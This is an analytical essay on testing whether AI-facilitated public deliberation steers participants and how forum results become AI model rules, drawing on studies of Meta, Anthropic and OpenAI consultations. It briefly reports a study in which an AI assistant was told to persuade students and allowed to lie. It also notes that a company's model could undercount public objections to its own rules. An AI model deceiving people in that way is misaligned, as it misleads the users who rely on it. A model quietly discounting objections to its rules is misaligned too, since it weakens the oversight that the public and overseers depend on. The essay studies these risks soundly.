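The experiment has weaknesses. Its participants read alone, while people at the forum can ask questions but also have to face those they disagree with, so both the verdict and the arguments might have a larger effect there. The result also depends on which arguments the organiser selects, and a one-sided page would produce a large but undesirable "arguments" effect. Showing a verdict may hint at what the organiser wants, so a few points of the verdict's effect may come from demand effects. If some groups at the forum rejected the proposal, the organiser can show their verdict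 to some readers and see whether support falls by a similar amount.

### When following the verdict is reasonable

Some of the 4 or 5 points from the verdict can reflect good reasoning. Suppose people disagree about a fact, such as whether a chat disappears from the company's computers when a user deletes it. A reader starts out giving each answer a 50% chance. Ten people look into it separately, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The reader should multiply her odds of "yes" by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for each person who says yes, and divide them by 1.5 for each who says no. If eight say yes and two say no, her odds become 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1 (a 92% probability), so she has good reason to take their answers into account.

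Now suppose only one of the eight looked into it and the other seven copied him. The reader then has one independent yes and two independent noes. The odds are 1.5 to the power of −1, or 2 to 3, and the probability that the chat disappears falls to 40%, so the same eight-to-two verdict should make her slightly more doubtful than she was at the start.

This suggests a further test using two votes that many forums can record, a private one before the discussion and a public one after it. An organiser can choose a group that voted eight to two both times, then tell some readers about the first vote and others about the second. Readers who treat the verdict as evidence should care how the members reached it. They might give more weight to the first vote, because the members had not yet influenced each other, or to the second, because the members had heard more arguments. If readers respond the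 same way whether the members thought separately, discussed the evidence or copied one speaker, they are probably just following the majority.

Many questions about AI behaviour are not factual, and for these a majority is weaker evidence. A participant learns little about whether she should value convenience more than privacy from hearing that eight other people do. But she might reasonably think that a rule for millions of users should be one most of them can accept. The majority's view is then itself a reason for her answer, and one she can state openly. A survey can separate her view of the rule from her own preference by asking in one question what she would choose for herself and in another what rule she thinks the company should adopt for everyone.

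### Private answers, delayed surveys and costly choices

The easiest test for organisers who can't run such experiments is to compare what people say in front of the group with what they say in private. If 80% of a group raise their hands for a proposal and 68% support it on a confidential form a few minutes later, about 12 points of the public support were probably insincere. The test misses people who sincerely support the proposal because others do, and people who doubt that the form is confidential, an understandable doubt if a company's software has been recording every word.

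Hiding people's choices from researchers may also create a demand effect. In some laboratory studies, people gave less money to strangers when the researchers could not see their choices. The obvious explanation is that they had been generous to impress the researchers. De Quidt and colleagues cite another from the economist George Loewenstein, who suggested that when researchers go to great lengths to hide choices, people may conclude that they are expected to be selfish.

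A delayed survey tests whether a change outlasts the event. The wish to please a facilitator should fade after the event, and Tanzania's organisers interviewed participants confidentially by telephone some weeks later. However, sincere conformity can last, and people can forget the facts that persuaded them, so an effect that halves in six months is ambiguous. The follow-ups to the America in One Room polls a year later mostly concerned voting and don't resolve this.

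People may also repeat an old answer just to be consistent. Mummolo and Peterson mention that the political scientists James Druckman and Thomas Leeper guarded against this by asking the key question only in the last of several surveys. An organiser could leave a question out of the first two surveys for a random half of the participants. If their later answers differ from those of the other half, repeated questioning has affected the result.

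A third approach is to make the answer cost money. Participants could decide, for example, whether to give part of their fee to a group that campaigns for or against the proposal. Someone who might tick "favour" just to be polite would be less willing to donate. The evidence that costs reduce demand effects is mixed. In de Quidt and colleagues' experiments, online participants responded about equally to the researchers' signals whether their choices involved real money or were hypothetical. But in a tedious typing task, the stronger signals had about 3.5 times as much effect on people who received no performance bonus as on people who did. The sums were small, and larger ones might work better. Even so, a sincere follower would donate as readily as someone who had been persuaded, and poorer participants would find the same donation harder to make.

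### Testing the reasons behind an answer

Sincere followers pass all three of these tests because the tests check only participants' answers. An organiser can identify these followers only by asking participants for their reasons.

One way to tell persuasion from conformity and demand effects is to ask participants to state the best case against their own position. People who hold the opposing position can then judge, without knowing who wrote what, whether they would accept the statement as their own. If participants who changed their minds can explain both sides much better than before, they have at least understood what they were choosing between. But this doesn't show that the arguments changed their minds. A well-educated participant may describe both sides perfectly and still vote with her friends, while another may have been persuaded by a good argument she can't put into words. The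 organiser should therefore compare each person's statement with one she wrote before the forum rather than with other people's.

A rebuttal provides a more direct test. After the forum, each participant names the argument that mattered most to her. The organiser then randomly shows her either a strong, truthful reply to that argument or an equally strong, truthful reply to one she didn't mention. If her opinion rests on the argument she named, the first reply should move her more. For example, if support fell by 9 points among participants who saw a reply to their own argument and by 3 points among the rest, the 6-point difference would suggest that at least some participants gave their real reasons.

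If the two replies had the same effect, the stated reasons might not be why participants changed their views. But a participant with four good reasons could also lose one and keep her new view, or she might know an answer to the reply. A difference between the replies isn't conclusive either, because someone who defers easily may defer to the reply as she did to her group, especially if she thinks the organiser now wants her to change her mind back. Comparing the two kinds of reply controls for a general wish to please, but not for the impression that the organiser has singled out her argument as a mistake. Equally strong replies are also difficult to write, so an organiser should have other people rate them beforehand.

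### Whether opinions fit people's reasons better afterwards

Simon Niemeyer and colleagues developed a broader measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, which they describe in *How Deliberation Happens* (2023). Participants rate how far they agree with a list of considerations, such as "people forget what they have told a chatbot", and then rank several policies. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are. If a group is reasoning consistently, pairs who agree more about the considerations should also agree more about the policies, and the index is higher when the two levels of agreement match more closely.

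Suppose that Ana and Ben's considerations have a correlation of 0.8 and their policy rankings a correlation of 0.6, a gap of 0.2. For Ana and Carl, the correlations are 0.1 and 0.2, a gap of 0.1. The average gap is 0.15. If Ben and Carl both adopt Ana's ranking because she is confident, but keep their own considerations, their rankings match hers perfectly. The gap between Ana and Ben stays at 0.2, but the gap between Ana and Carl grows to 0.9, so the average rises to 0.55 and the index falls. If Carl had instead accepted some of Ana's considerations and moved towards her policies for that reason, his correlations with hers might have risen to 0.6 and 0.7, and the gap would have stayed at 0.1.

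The index can therefore show when people agree on a position but not on the reasons for it, which private ballots and delayed surveys miss. Groups that still disagree can also score well, provided that they disagree consistently. Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums and found that it rose in the great majority. It rose most where organisers had first spent time helping the group agree on how to deliberate.

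A higher score is encouraging, but conformity can also produce one. A participant who trusts her group may adopt its reasons along with its conclusion, or choose the conclusion first and then agree with whatever supports it. An AI-written briefing could have the same effect if it paired each policy with a neat set of considerations, because people who learned the pairings would become more consistent without weighing the considerations. The index also misses any reason that the organisers left off their list of considerations. It measures how well reasons and opinions fit together across the group, but doesn't measure the quality of the reasons.

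### Combining the tests

Each test misses something different, so organisers need to look for a pattern across several tests. A participant who sincerely follows her group gives the same answer in private, keeps it for months and may even pay to support it, but a rebuttal of the arguments should not move her because she never relied on them. A participant who is trying to please the sponsor may recite its arguments well, but should respond to a message that the sponsor expects the opposite answer. Someone persuaded by a single good argument should respond to the rebuttal but not to the message about the sponsor, and her new view may fade within months once she has forgotten the argument. In that case, a delayed survey alone would make the follower look more thoughtful than the person who was persuaded.

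Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If an organiser runs seven independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will suggest steering when there is none. An organiser who chooses what to report after seeing the results can also publish only the reassuring ones. Both problems are smaller if the organiser announces beforehand which tests they will run, which result of each would count as a warning, and the smallest effect the sample could detect.

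Few forums have enough participants to run all of these tests. Randomly splitting 400 people in half for the sponsor's message and again for the rebuttal would leave about 100 in each combination. It makes more sense to use the forum for tests that need people who have deliberated, such as private answers, the opposing case and the Deliberative Reason Index. The experiment with arguments and verdicts can use a separate, much larger online sample. For the demand test, de Quidt and colleagues recommend repeating a few questions at the end of a study with an explicit signal added. In their experiments, this gave similar ranges to using separate groups and needed far fewer people. At a forum, it also wouldn't affect the main answers, because participants would already have given them.

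## Checking whether participants' trust is deserved

Organisers often skip expensive experiments and just ask participants whether they trusted the process. But "trust" can mean at least four things, and a forum may raise one kind of trust while lowering another.

| What a person trusts | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| The process | Did both sides get a fair hearing? |
| The AI running it | Would you rely on this system's summary of a session you had missed? |
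| The sponsor | Will the company act on a result it dislikes? |
| AI in general | Do you expect AI to do more good than harm? |

A participant might consider the discussion fair and the software competent, yet expect the company to ignore the result. Another might dislike AI in general but trust a speaking queue after watching it give everyone 45 seconds. If a survey's only question is whether they "trust this", the two will be rating different things and the average will mean little.

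### Why satisfaction proves little

Organisers have a good reason to care about satisfaction. According to research on procedural fairness reviewed in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022), people accept decisions more readily when they have had a say. It also suggests that they judge fairness largely by how decision makers treat them, for example whether the decision makers seem honest, respectful and polite. Almost any modern chatbot is polite, whether or not it presents the arguments fairly.

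Tessler and colleagues, who developed the Habermas Machine, count it as a good sign that its users mostly felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure. They also cite an evaluation in which participants on Stanford's automated platform rated their discussions about as highly as people with human moderators did. One of the statements participants rated was that "opposing arguments were considered", which they could judge only for arguments that came up.

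A person who was steered without noticing would feel no pressure and could be as satisfied as someone who wasn't steered. In Parisi and colleagues' experiments, for instance, people praised the AI for including everyone even though participation had not become more equal.

Suppose 90% of fair forums and 85% of steered ones end with high satisfaction. If an observer starts with even odds that a forum is fair or steered, high satisfaction changes the odds only to 18 to 17 in favour of fair. Low satisfaction is more informative, because it changes them to 3 to 2 in favour of steered. Organisers should therefore investigate complaints, but they can't treat the absence of complaints as proof of fairness.

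### How deliberation changes political trust

People who take part in mini-publics seem to become more positive about politics. Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs combined 100 studies of democratic innovations published between 1980 and 2020 and found that mini-publics improved participants' political attitudes, knowledge and reasoning skills. But van der Does and Jacquet, who reviewed 60 studies in *Small-scale deliberation and mass democracy*, call the evidence tentative for most long-term effects on participants and most effects on everyone else.

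Among people who only hear about a mini-public, its effect on political support depends on whether the government adopts its recommendations. Van Dijk and Lefevere had 3,102 Belgians read about an imaginary mini-public on transport policy, whose recommendations the government adopted fully, partly or not at all. A comparison group read about the government deciding without a mini-public. Political support was higher than in the comparison group when the government adopted all the recommendations, and lower when it adopted none. Earlier studies had found modest gains in support, but most either ignored whether the recommendations were adopted or described only successful cases. According to OECD figures that Van Dijk and Lefevere cite, governments fully implemented the recommendations of only about four in ten of 55 mini-publics.

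The measure of support combined judgements of the government, the process and the outcome. A sponsor could therefore raise such a score by adopting the recommendations, even if the facilitator had steered the group towards them.

Outside experiments, many people never learn enough about a mini-public to react to it. *Citizen participation does not resolve political mistrust*, from the University of Twente, describes Jelle Turkenburg's study of a citizens' assembly and three participatory budgets in the Netherlands. About three quarters of the people surveyed knew something about the process, but often only about the vote. In most cases, knowing more did not lead to greater political trust. The people who knew most were already more engaged or more trusting. Some interviewees called the exercises "pseudocracy" because they decided only minor matters.

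### Trust in AI after a forum about AI

These findings concern trust in politics, and both reviews cover only studies published before Meta's 2023 forum, so they can't show whether discussing AI makes people trust it more. An AI facilitator complicates the question further, because participants spend hours using the kind of technology they are judging. Someone who found the facilitator pleasant might become more relaxed about chatbots in general and then support looser rules for them, without having heard a new argument.

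An organiser can detect this by randomly giving some groups a human facilitator and asking everyone about AI in general before and after the event. If trust in AI rises by 0.6 points in the AI-run groups and 0.1 points in the others, the AI facilitator accounts for about 0.5 points of the rise. If support for looser rules also rises more in the AI-run groups, the AI facilitator has influenced the result, possibly just by giving participants a good impression of AI. A rise in both kinds of group would more likely come from the briefing, the experts or the other participants.

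### Who stays away from deliberation run by AI

Many people would rather not take part in an AI-assisted forum. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of 1,850 people chosen to match the German adult population. Each person read about six tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to an AI and three to humans. After each description, people said how interested they would be in joining and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

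Attributing a task to AI lowered interest by 0.30 points and expected quality by 0.29, fairly small effects of about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. People were especially reluctant to let AI summarise, organise or combine arguments, which researchers often consider its most promising uses. They rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking.

The penalty was larger among people who saw greater risks in AI. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, it was about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation more worried than average and 0.13 for someone one standard deviation less worried. The penalty was smaller for people who saw more benefits in AI, used it more often or thought it could have human qualities such as a sense of humour. Someone one standard deviation above average on all three of these measures and one below average on worry would slightly prefer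 the AI.

The experiment measured stated interest, which requires no commitment, and showed each person both AI and human versions, which may have made the contrast more noticeable than it would be in a real invitation. But even a modest difference in who accepts can distort a forum about AI. Suppose half a city welcomes AI and half distrusts it, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second support a permissive rule, so citywide support is 50%. If 10% of the first group and 8% of the second accept the invitation, support in the forum starts at about 52%. If only 5% of the second group accept, it starts at about 57%.

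Weighting the sample by age and education probably won't correct this, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch say that the divide does not follow familiar social ones. A recruiter should ask about attitudes to AI in the first survey, before mentioning who will run the discussion, and compare those who later accept with those who refuse. The organiser can then invite more sceptics, offer groups with human facilitators or weight the results by attitude to AI, though weighting works only if the sceptics who take part resemble those who refused.

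Self-selection also inflates the trust ratings. The people most likely to distrust an AI facilitator never fill in the final questionnaire, so an average of 4.5 out of 5 reflects only the views of those who were willing to try it.

### Cohen and Kugelberg's objection

The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg have questioned whether participants trust the AI for good reasons. Their letter in *Science* in May 2025 responded to the Habermas Machine experiments, in which participants rated the AI's statements as less biased than those of human mediators. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises the letter as a concern about perceived objectivity. People may accept an AI mediator's statement because they think a machine is objective, when its output depends on its designers' choices about ranking and training.

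The designers' choice of ranking rule can determine which group statement wins. For example, five people might rate two statements from 0 to 10, giving the first 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 and the second 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. The first wins if the rule picks the highest average (7.4 against 5.8), but the second wins if the rule protects the least satisfied person (5 against 1). Tessler and colleagues report that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine was tested with both kinds of rule, and they present the ability to change the rule as an advantage. A participant who assumes that the machine simply calculates the common ground would not know that someone had chosen the rule.

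Tessler and colleagues do not answer the letter in their 2026 paper. They worry more about the opposite problem, that people might reject good statements because an algorithm wrote them. They recommend explaining how the system works and showing evidence that it works well. This would also help with Cohen and Kugelberg's concern if the explanation covers the choices that could have favoured a different statement. An explanation written only to build trust might leave those out.

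Experiments that change only the label on a text provide limited support for the objection. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared policy messages with an AI label, a human label or no label, and found that the AI label did not make them less persuasive. But that label described an "expert AI model", which may have added some prestige. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes mixed results. In one experiment, people found arguments less persuasive when the label said AI. In another, they preferred an AI's legal advice to a lawyer's only when they didn't know the source.

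*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labelling comments as human-written misled people. Among participants who correctly remembered the label, comments containing fallacies scored 3.35 for logic when attributed to a person, 2.48 when attributed to an AI, and 2.35 in the control group. The label made no difference to the scores of comments without fallacies.

These results count against a general tendency to overrate what machines write. But most concern arguments, advice or advertisements, in which the writer takes a side. A mediator's statement is supposed to report what other people think, so a reputation for impartiality may matter more. Participants in an AI-run forum have also agreed to let an AI mediate, and may be more likely than the general public to think it objective.

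The direct test would be to show groups identical statements and randomly tell them that a person or an AI wrote each one. To avoid lying, an organiser could have a human mediator review an AI's draft and adopt it unchanged, then tell some participants only that a mediator approved the text and others only that an AI drafted it. Both descriptions would be true, though slightly weaker than a label naming the author.

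The organiser should also test a version of each statement that omits the minority's main reason. Suppose 70% of participants accept the complete statement under the human label and 74% under the AI label, while 50% and 68% accept the incomplete one. Omitting the reason then lowers acceptance by 20 points under the human label but only 6 under the AI label, which suggests that people check the AI's work less carefully. If the two drops become similar once participants learn how designers chose the ranking rule, Cohen and Kugelberg's explanation is probably right.

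### Whether people stop trusting an assistant that is always wrong

If people begin with too much trust in an AI, experience might correct it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested this with American psychology students. The students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. In the largest experiment, with 420 students, the AI was right in all of the first four rounds for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it argued against the correct answer that the student had been most confident about. Some students received only a one-line hint in each round instead of a conversation. Among those who had conversations, the following shares adopted the AI's wrong answer in the fifth round.

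| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each round | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see it | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the bad assistant. Those who did not see them followed it at least as readily as the good one, and the 10-point difference could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the two assistants persuaded 90% and 89% of students on the last question, which was one the student had felt unsure about. Trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes.

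Feedback also had a drawback, because once the assistant had earned the students' trust, it persuaded two thirds of them to give up a correct answer. Four correct answers justify some trust in an assistant, but they don't guarantee that its fifth answer will be correct.

Students' ratings of the assistants poorly predicted their behaviour. In the earlier experiment without feedback, students estimated that the assistant with the bad record made more errors than the one with the good record (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they still followed the bad assistant's advice. A forum survey might therefore find some doubts about an AI that participants still relied on.

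The researchers had instructed the assistant to persuade and allowed it to lie, so an ordinary facilitator should mislead people much less. But participants in a forum are more like the students who got no feedback, because nobody can show them the correct answer on whether chatbots should remember their users. After each session, an organiser could still show participants which of the chatbot's factual claims were wrong and which essential arguments it had left out.

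### Making the process worse on purpose

If participants' trust depends on the quality of the process, it should fall when the process gets worse. An organiser can test this with separate volunteers, as in the reversal test for chatbots. Some groups get the normal process, and others get a deliberately flawed one, such as one where the facilitator cuts short one side's arguments. Varying something irrelevant to fairness, such as how friendly the facilitator sounds, also helps. Invented average ratings of trust in the process, from 0 to 10, might look like this.

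| | Friendly facilitator | Plain facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time for both sides | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Opponents cut short | 7.9 | 6.9 |

Friendliness raises the score by a full point, while cutting short half the debate lowers it by only 0.2. A forum with these results could not use a score of 8 as evidence of fairness, because an unfair process scored nearly the same.

The fault has to be serious enough that trust ought to fall. The organiser can check this by having independent reviewers read the transcripts, or by seeing whether the fault changed the group's conclusions. The organiser also needs to average supporters' and opponents' ratings separately, because supporters may not notice that the other side got less time. Similarly, people who agreed with Jakesch and colleagues' slanted assistant seldom found it unbalanced.

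Finally, the organiser should tell the volunteers about the fault and ask about trust again. If their ratings drop only then, they cared about equal time but could not tell it was missing. Participants in the real forum would be no more able to notice, so before being asked whether the process was fair, they would need to see a record of how long each side spoke.

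## Judging rules for AI behaviour that come from deliberation

Most people affected by a forum's result did not take part in the forum. They encounter the result later, as a rule that a chatbot follows. For example, the chatbot may start to remember their conversations, and its maker may cite a forum that approved of this. After the forum's final survey, somebody chose which results to use, turned them into instructions, weighed them against the company's other plans and trained a model to follow them. Each of these steps can change the outcome as much as a slanted briefing can.

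### From public input to rule at three companies

*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, reviews what the leading AI companies had done to consult the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's largest consultation. The main cases compare as follows.

| | Meta's forum, 2023 | Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 |
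|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,545 people in four countries | About 1,000 Americans | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| Source of the questions | Proposals written by the organisers | Rules proposed by participants, after examples from the organisers | Prompts and answers chosen by OpenAI |
| Main job of the AI | Chairing the groups | Learning the resulting principles | Writing the answers, applying the current rules and suggesting changes |
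| What changed | Strategy on chatbot memory, according to Meta | A model trained on the principles | The text of OpenAI's rules |
| Discussion between participants | Yes | No | No |
| Opinion change measured | Yes, with a comparison group | No | No |

Meta's forum provides the best evidence about participants' opinions, but it is unclear how much those opinions affected the product. Meta said the findings informed its strategy on memory, without connecting any result to a specific feature. This matters because 78.0% of the American participants supported memory if users were notified and could delete it, while 34.0% supported it for users who had not been informed. If a chatbot mentioned its memory only deep in the terms of service, neither figure would measure support for that practice.

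Collective Constitutional AI linked the principles to the model much more closely. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, trained a model on the principles the exercise produced. Landemore reports that in some areas this model's answers were less biased than those of the standard model, whose principles Anthropic had written internally.

However, the participants voted on each other's statements without discussing them. Their votes record what they already thought, and cannot show whether a good argument would have changed anyone's mind. Voting this way avoids the pressures of a discussion group, but organisers can still steer the result through their examples and editing. In any such exercise, someone has to remove abuse, merge overlapping statements and reword the rest so that a model can learn from them. For example, some participants might write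 that a chatbot should never preach, and others that it should warn people who are about to do something harmful. An editor who merges the two into "raise ethical concerns tactfully" has created a principle that neither side proposed. To check such a principle, an auditor needs the original statements, the edits and the votes on each.

In 2023, OpenAI's first programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and funded them to develop ways of consulting the public. Because the teams were developing methods, the programme offers no single set of rules to trace. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

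The 2025 exercise did lead to changes in the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four AI-written answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is disputed. They explained their choices and could write their own criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

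OpenAI tried two ways of turning these gaps into new rules. In the first, a model suggested a change to the Spec, the ranking model applied the changed text, and the suggestion was kept if the new ranking was closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and suggested a change, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported it. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as how people would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

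OpenAI staff then weighed the suggestions against safety policy, planned product changes and risks such as mass manipulation. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected others as unworkable or wrong in principle. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time, so the baseline is 50%. The figure should also be compared with how often two participants agree with each other, because 80% is impressive if they agree 70% of the time but less so if they agree 90% of the time. Some of the agreement may also come from the model's training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the rules. To test this, a researcher could have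 the model rank the answers again without the Spec. If agreement fell only to 78%, the exercise would be poor evidence that the public endorses the document.

OpenAI also concedes that people judged each behaviour in isolation. They could approve of erotic content, for example, without having to consider children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. These issues might have come up in a discussion. OpenAI concludes that better methods would give people more context and more time to deliberate.

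### What the companies do in 2026

By late 2026, it had become common for AI developers to publish a rulebook for their models. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers around the world have begun to do this, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write one. In the two best-documented cases, the public can comment, but each company's staff decide what the rulebook says.

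Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company describes the document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the constitution with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, and Claude's tens of millions of users had no part in it.

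Anthropic had consulted users about a broader question in 2025, when an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 of them, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Anthropic (2026) reports in its first public benefit report that many wanted more time for life outside work. The interviews reached far more people than any forum has, but all of them were already Claude users. Knowing that many users want more free time is also not enough to decide what a chatbot should refuse to do.

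At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that many changes since 2024 have followed public feedback, which the company gathers through forms, published criticism and exercises like the one in 2025.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a rewrite that reorganises the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that new sections cover how a model should use past chats and memories, which Meta's forum discussed. OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. This will collect objections from people motivated to write in, but it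 can't show how common those objections are or whether people would still hold them after discussing them.

OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so changing the Spec may not change how a chatbot behaves. Anyone tracing a rule therefore has to test the model too. For example, if the rule is that a chatbot should ask before using something it remembers, a tester can run the same 500 conversations before and after training and count how often it asks.

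### Whether a steered rule belongs to the organiser

Deliberation is supposed to give a rule authority because of how people reached it. Hewitt and colleagues consider this an advantage of Deliberative Polls, since people who disagree about the right policy can still agree that the process was legitimate. But if the process was faulty, the rule loses that authority.

Critics of steered rules can argue that a rule is the public's own only if the public's reasoning decided it. On this view, if an equally reasonable briefing or facilitator would have led participants to the opposite rule, the organiser's choice of briefing or facilitator decided it, and the rule is the organiser's however many participants voted for it.

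Defenders reply that every procedure needs an agenda, and that the agenda can decide the outcome even when everyone is honest and well informed. For example, a forum might split into three equal camps over chatbot memory.

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On by default | Only if the user turns it on | Never |
| B | Only if the user turns it on | Never | On by default |
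| C | Never | On by default | Only if the user turns it on |

Camp C might think that if chatbots remember anyone, they should treat all users alike. Two thirds of participants prefer memory by default to memory on request, two thirds prefer memory on request to none, and two thirds prefer none to memory by default. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. The chair has to choose an order, and no order is neutral. If depending on the organiser's choices at all made a result illegitimate, no parliament or referendum could be legitimate either.

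This reply is sound, but it does not justify every result. In the example, the accurate finding is that the participants have no stable collective preference. A company that announced only the winner under its chosen order would be presenting its own choice as theirs. If instead two thirds of participants preferred memory on request to each of the alternatives, it would win whatever order the chair chose. As with the wording of questions, the test is whether the result holds under changes that a reasonable opponent would ask for.

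People need to be able to contest a result even if it survives those changes, because there may be a change nobody thought of that would overturn it. They should be able to see what the organisers rejected, propose a missing option or argument, and get either a new test or a public explanation of why there won't be one. For example, a charity for people with memory loss might point out that the briefing on chatbot memory left these people out. If the charity had no right to object, the organisers would probably keep testing variations of the same incomplete briefing.

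How much steering matters depends on what the sponsor claims. A company can use a forum to find ideas and then justify a rule by its effects. Collective Constitutional AI reports a model with lower bias, which would be a good reason to adopt the model's principles even if a single employee had written them. But if the company claims a public mandate, it needs evidence that the public's reasons determined the rule. A steered forum can then be worse than no forum. People can criticise a rule that a company wrote alone as the company's choice, but critics of a rule with 78% support seem to be arguing with the public.

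### Why people who were not there should accept the rule

Even without steering, a changed majority may not persuade outsiders. Suppose that 45% of the public support a rule, and so do 45% of a random sample when they arrive at a forum. By the end, 70% of the sample support it, and the company adopts it. The sample's views no longer match the public's, because most people outside the forum still do not support the rule. Cristina Lafont asked why people outside should accept such a result.

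Fishkin's answer is that the 70% represents what the whole public would think under good conditions. The whole public was never in those conditions, so this is a prediction, and steering can make it false. If the briefing left out a strong objection, the 70% represents only what people would think after reading that briefing. Repeating the forum with a new sample would not expose the problem, because the second group would read the same briefing.

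The experiment that separates a forum's arguments from its verdict can partly test this prediction. Suppose support rises from 45% to 70% among the forum's participants and from 45% to 58% among outsiders who read only the arguments, but stays at 45% among outsiders who read neither the arguments nor the verdict. Then 13 of the participants' 25 points come from reasons that also persuade people who never met the facilitator or the group. The other 12 could come from the benefits of discussion or from steering. Fishkin's answer would be well supported for a figure of 58%, but not yet for 70%.

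The answer also applies only to the population the organisers sampled. In Meta's forum, Germans and Spaniards moved in opposite directions on whether chatbots should be human-like. OpenAI's participants lived in 19 countries, but about a third were in the United States and all could read English. Many users of a worldwide chatbot were not represented in either exercise.

Lafont's objection is weaker when people can opt out of a rule. OpenAI distinguishes between defaults, which users or developers can change, and hard rules, which they cannot. Someone who dislikes a default tone can ask for another without deferring to anyone. A hard rule needs a stronger justification because people who disagree with it cannot opt out. Yet in the 2025 exercise, OpenAI warned that it was less likely to adopt public suggestions about higher-ranked rules, so the public had the least influence over the rules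 that users cannot change.

OpenAI's caution is partly reasonable, since many hard rules concern catastrophic risks that people cannot assess by ranking four answers. But such rules also rest on value judgements. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear, which does not normally require diagnosing an urgent technical incident. For instance, an assembly could decide how much useful chemistry a chatbot should withhold to make an attack less likely, and experts could work out which answers that rules out.

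### When a company's own model helps to write its rules

In OpenAI's exercise, the company's models wrote the answers that people ranked. The models also interpreted the existing rules, suggested new ones and tested the suggestions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, credits several Claude models as contributors. These arrangements create a conflict of interest even if the models have no interests of their own, because each company trained its models and may profit from some rules more than others. The training can bias the models towards those rules without anyone having planned it.

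A subtler problem is circularity, because a model trained to follow the current rules may read an ambiguous sentence the way it was trained to and conclude that the rules already match what the public wants. OpenAI sorted suggestions into clarifications, where people wanted what OpenAI already intended, and changes of principle, where they wanted something different. Suppose that 40 of 100 objections challenge a principle, but the model classifies ten of those as requests for clearer wording. Reviewers then see only 30 challenges, and the people who made the other ten may get a better explanation of a rule they oppose.

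It makes sense to ask a model how it would apply a draft rule to difficult cases, because a rule is useless if the model misunderstands it. Having the model sort and weigh the public's objections is riskier, because errors can remove an objection before anyone has considered it.

An organiser can test whether the model undercounts objections by planting some among the public's comments. Before the model sorts them, people outside the company could, for example, add 50 comments that clearly challenge a principle and 50 that clearly ask for better wording, all in the style of real participants. If the model correctly labels 48 of the requests for clarity but only 35 of the challenges, it is undercounting the opposition. Independent readers can also check the model's work by sorting a random sample by hand. OpenAI has published the data from its 2025 exercise, so outsiders can repeat much of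 the analysis with other models.

Using another company's model removes one commercial interest but may leave a bias that the models share. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. She suggests having several models debate a draft to create a record of the positions they take and abandon, but notes that a few companies would still control all of them.

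### An assembly outside the companies

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue for a more radical remedy, a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister.

Their immediate concern is how fast AI should advance. They compare the companies to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts. Each hunter would prefer a share of the stag to a hare caught alone, but will chase the hare if he expects the others to leave. Companies and countries might likewise all prefer to advance more slowly but keep racing because they don't trust each other to slow down. They need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness they all believe.

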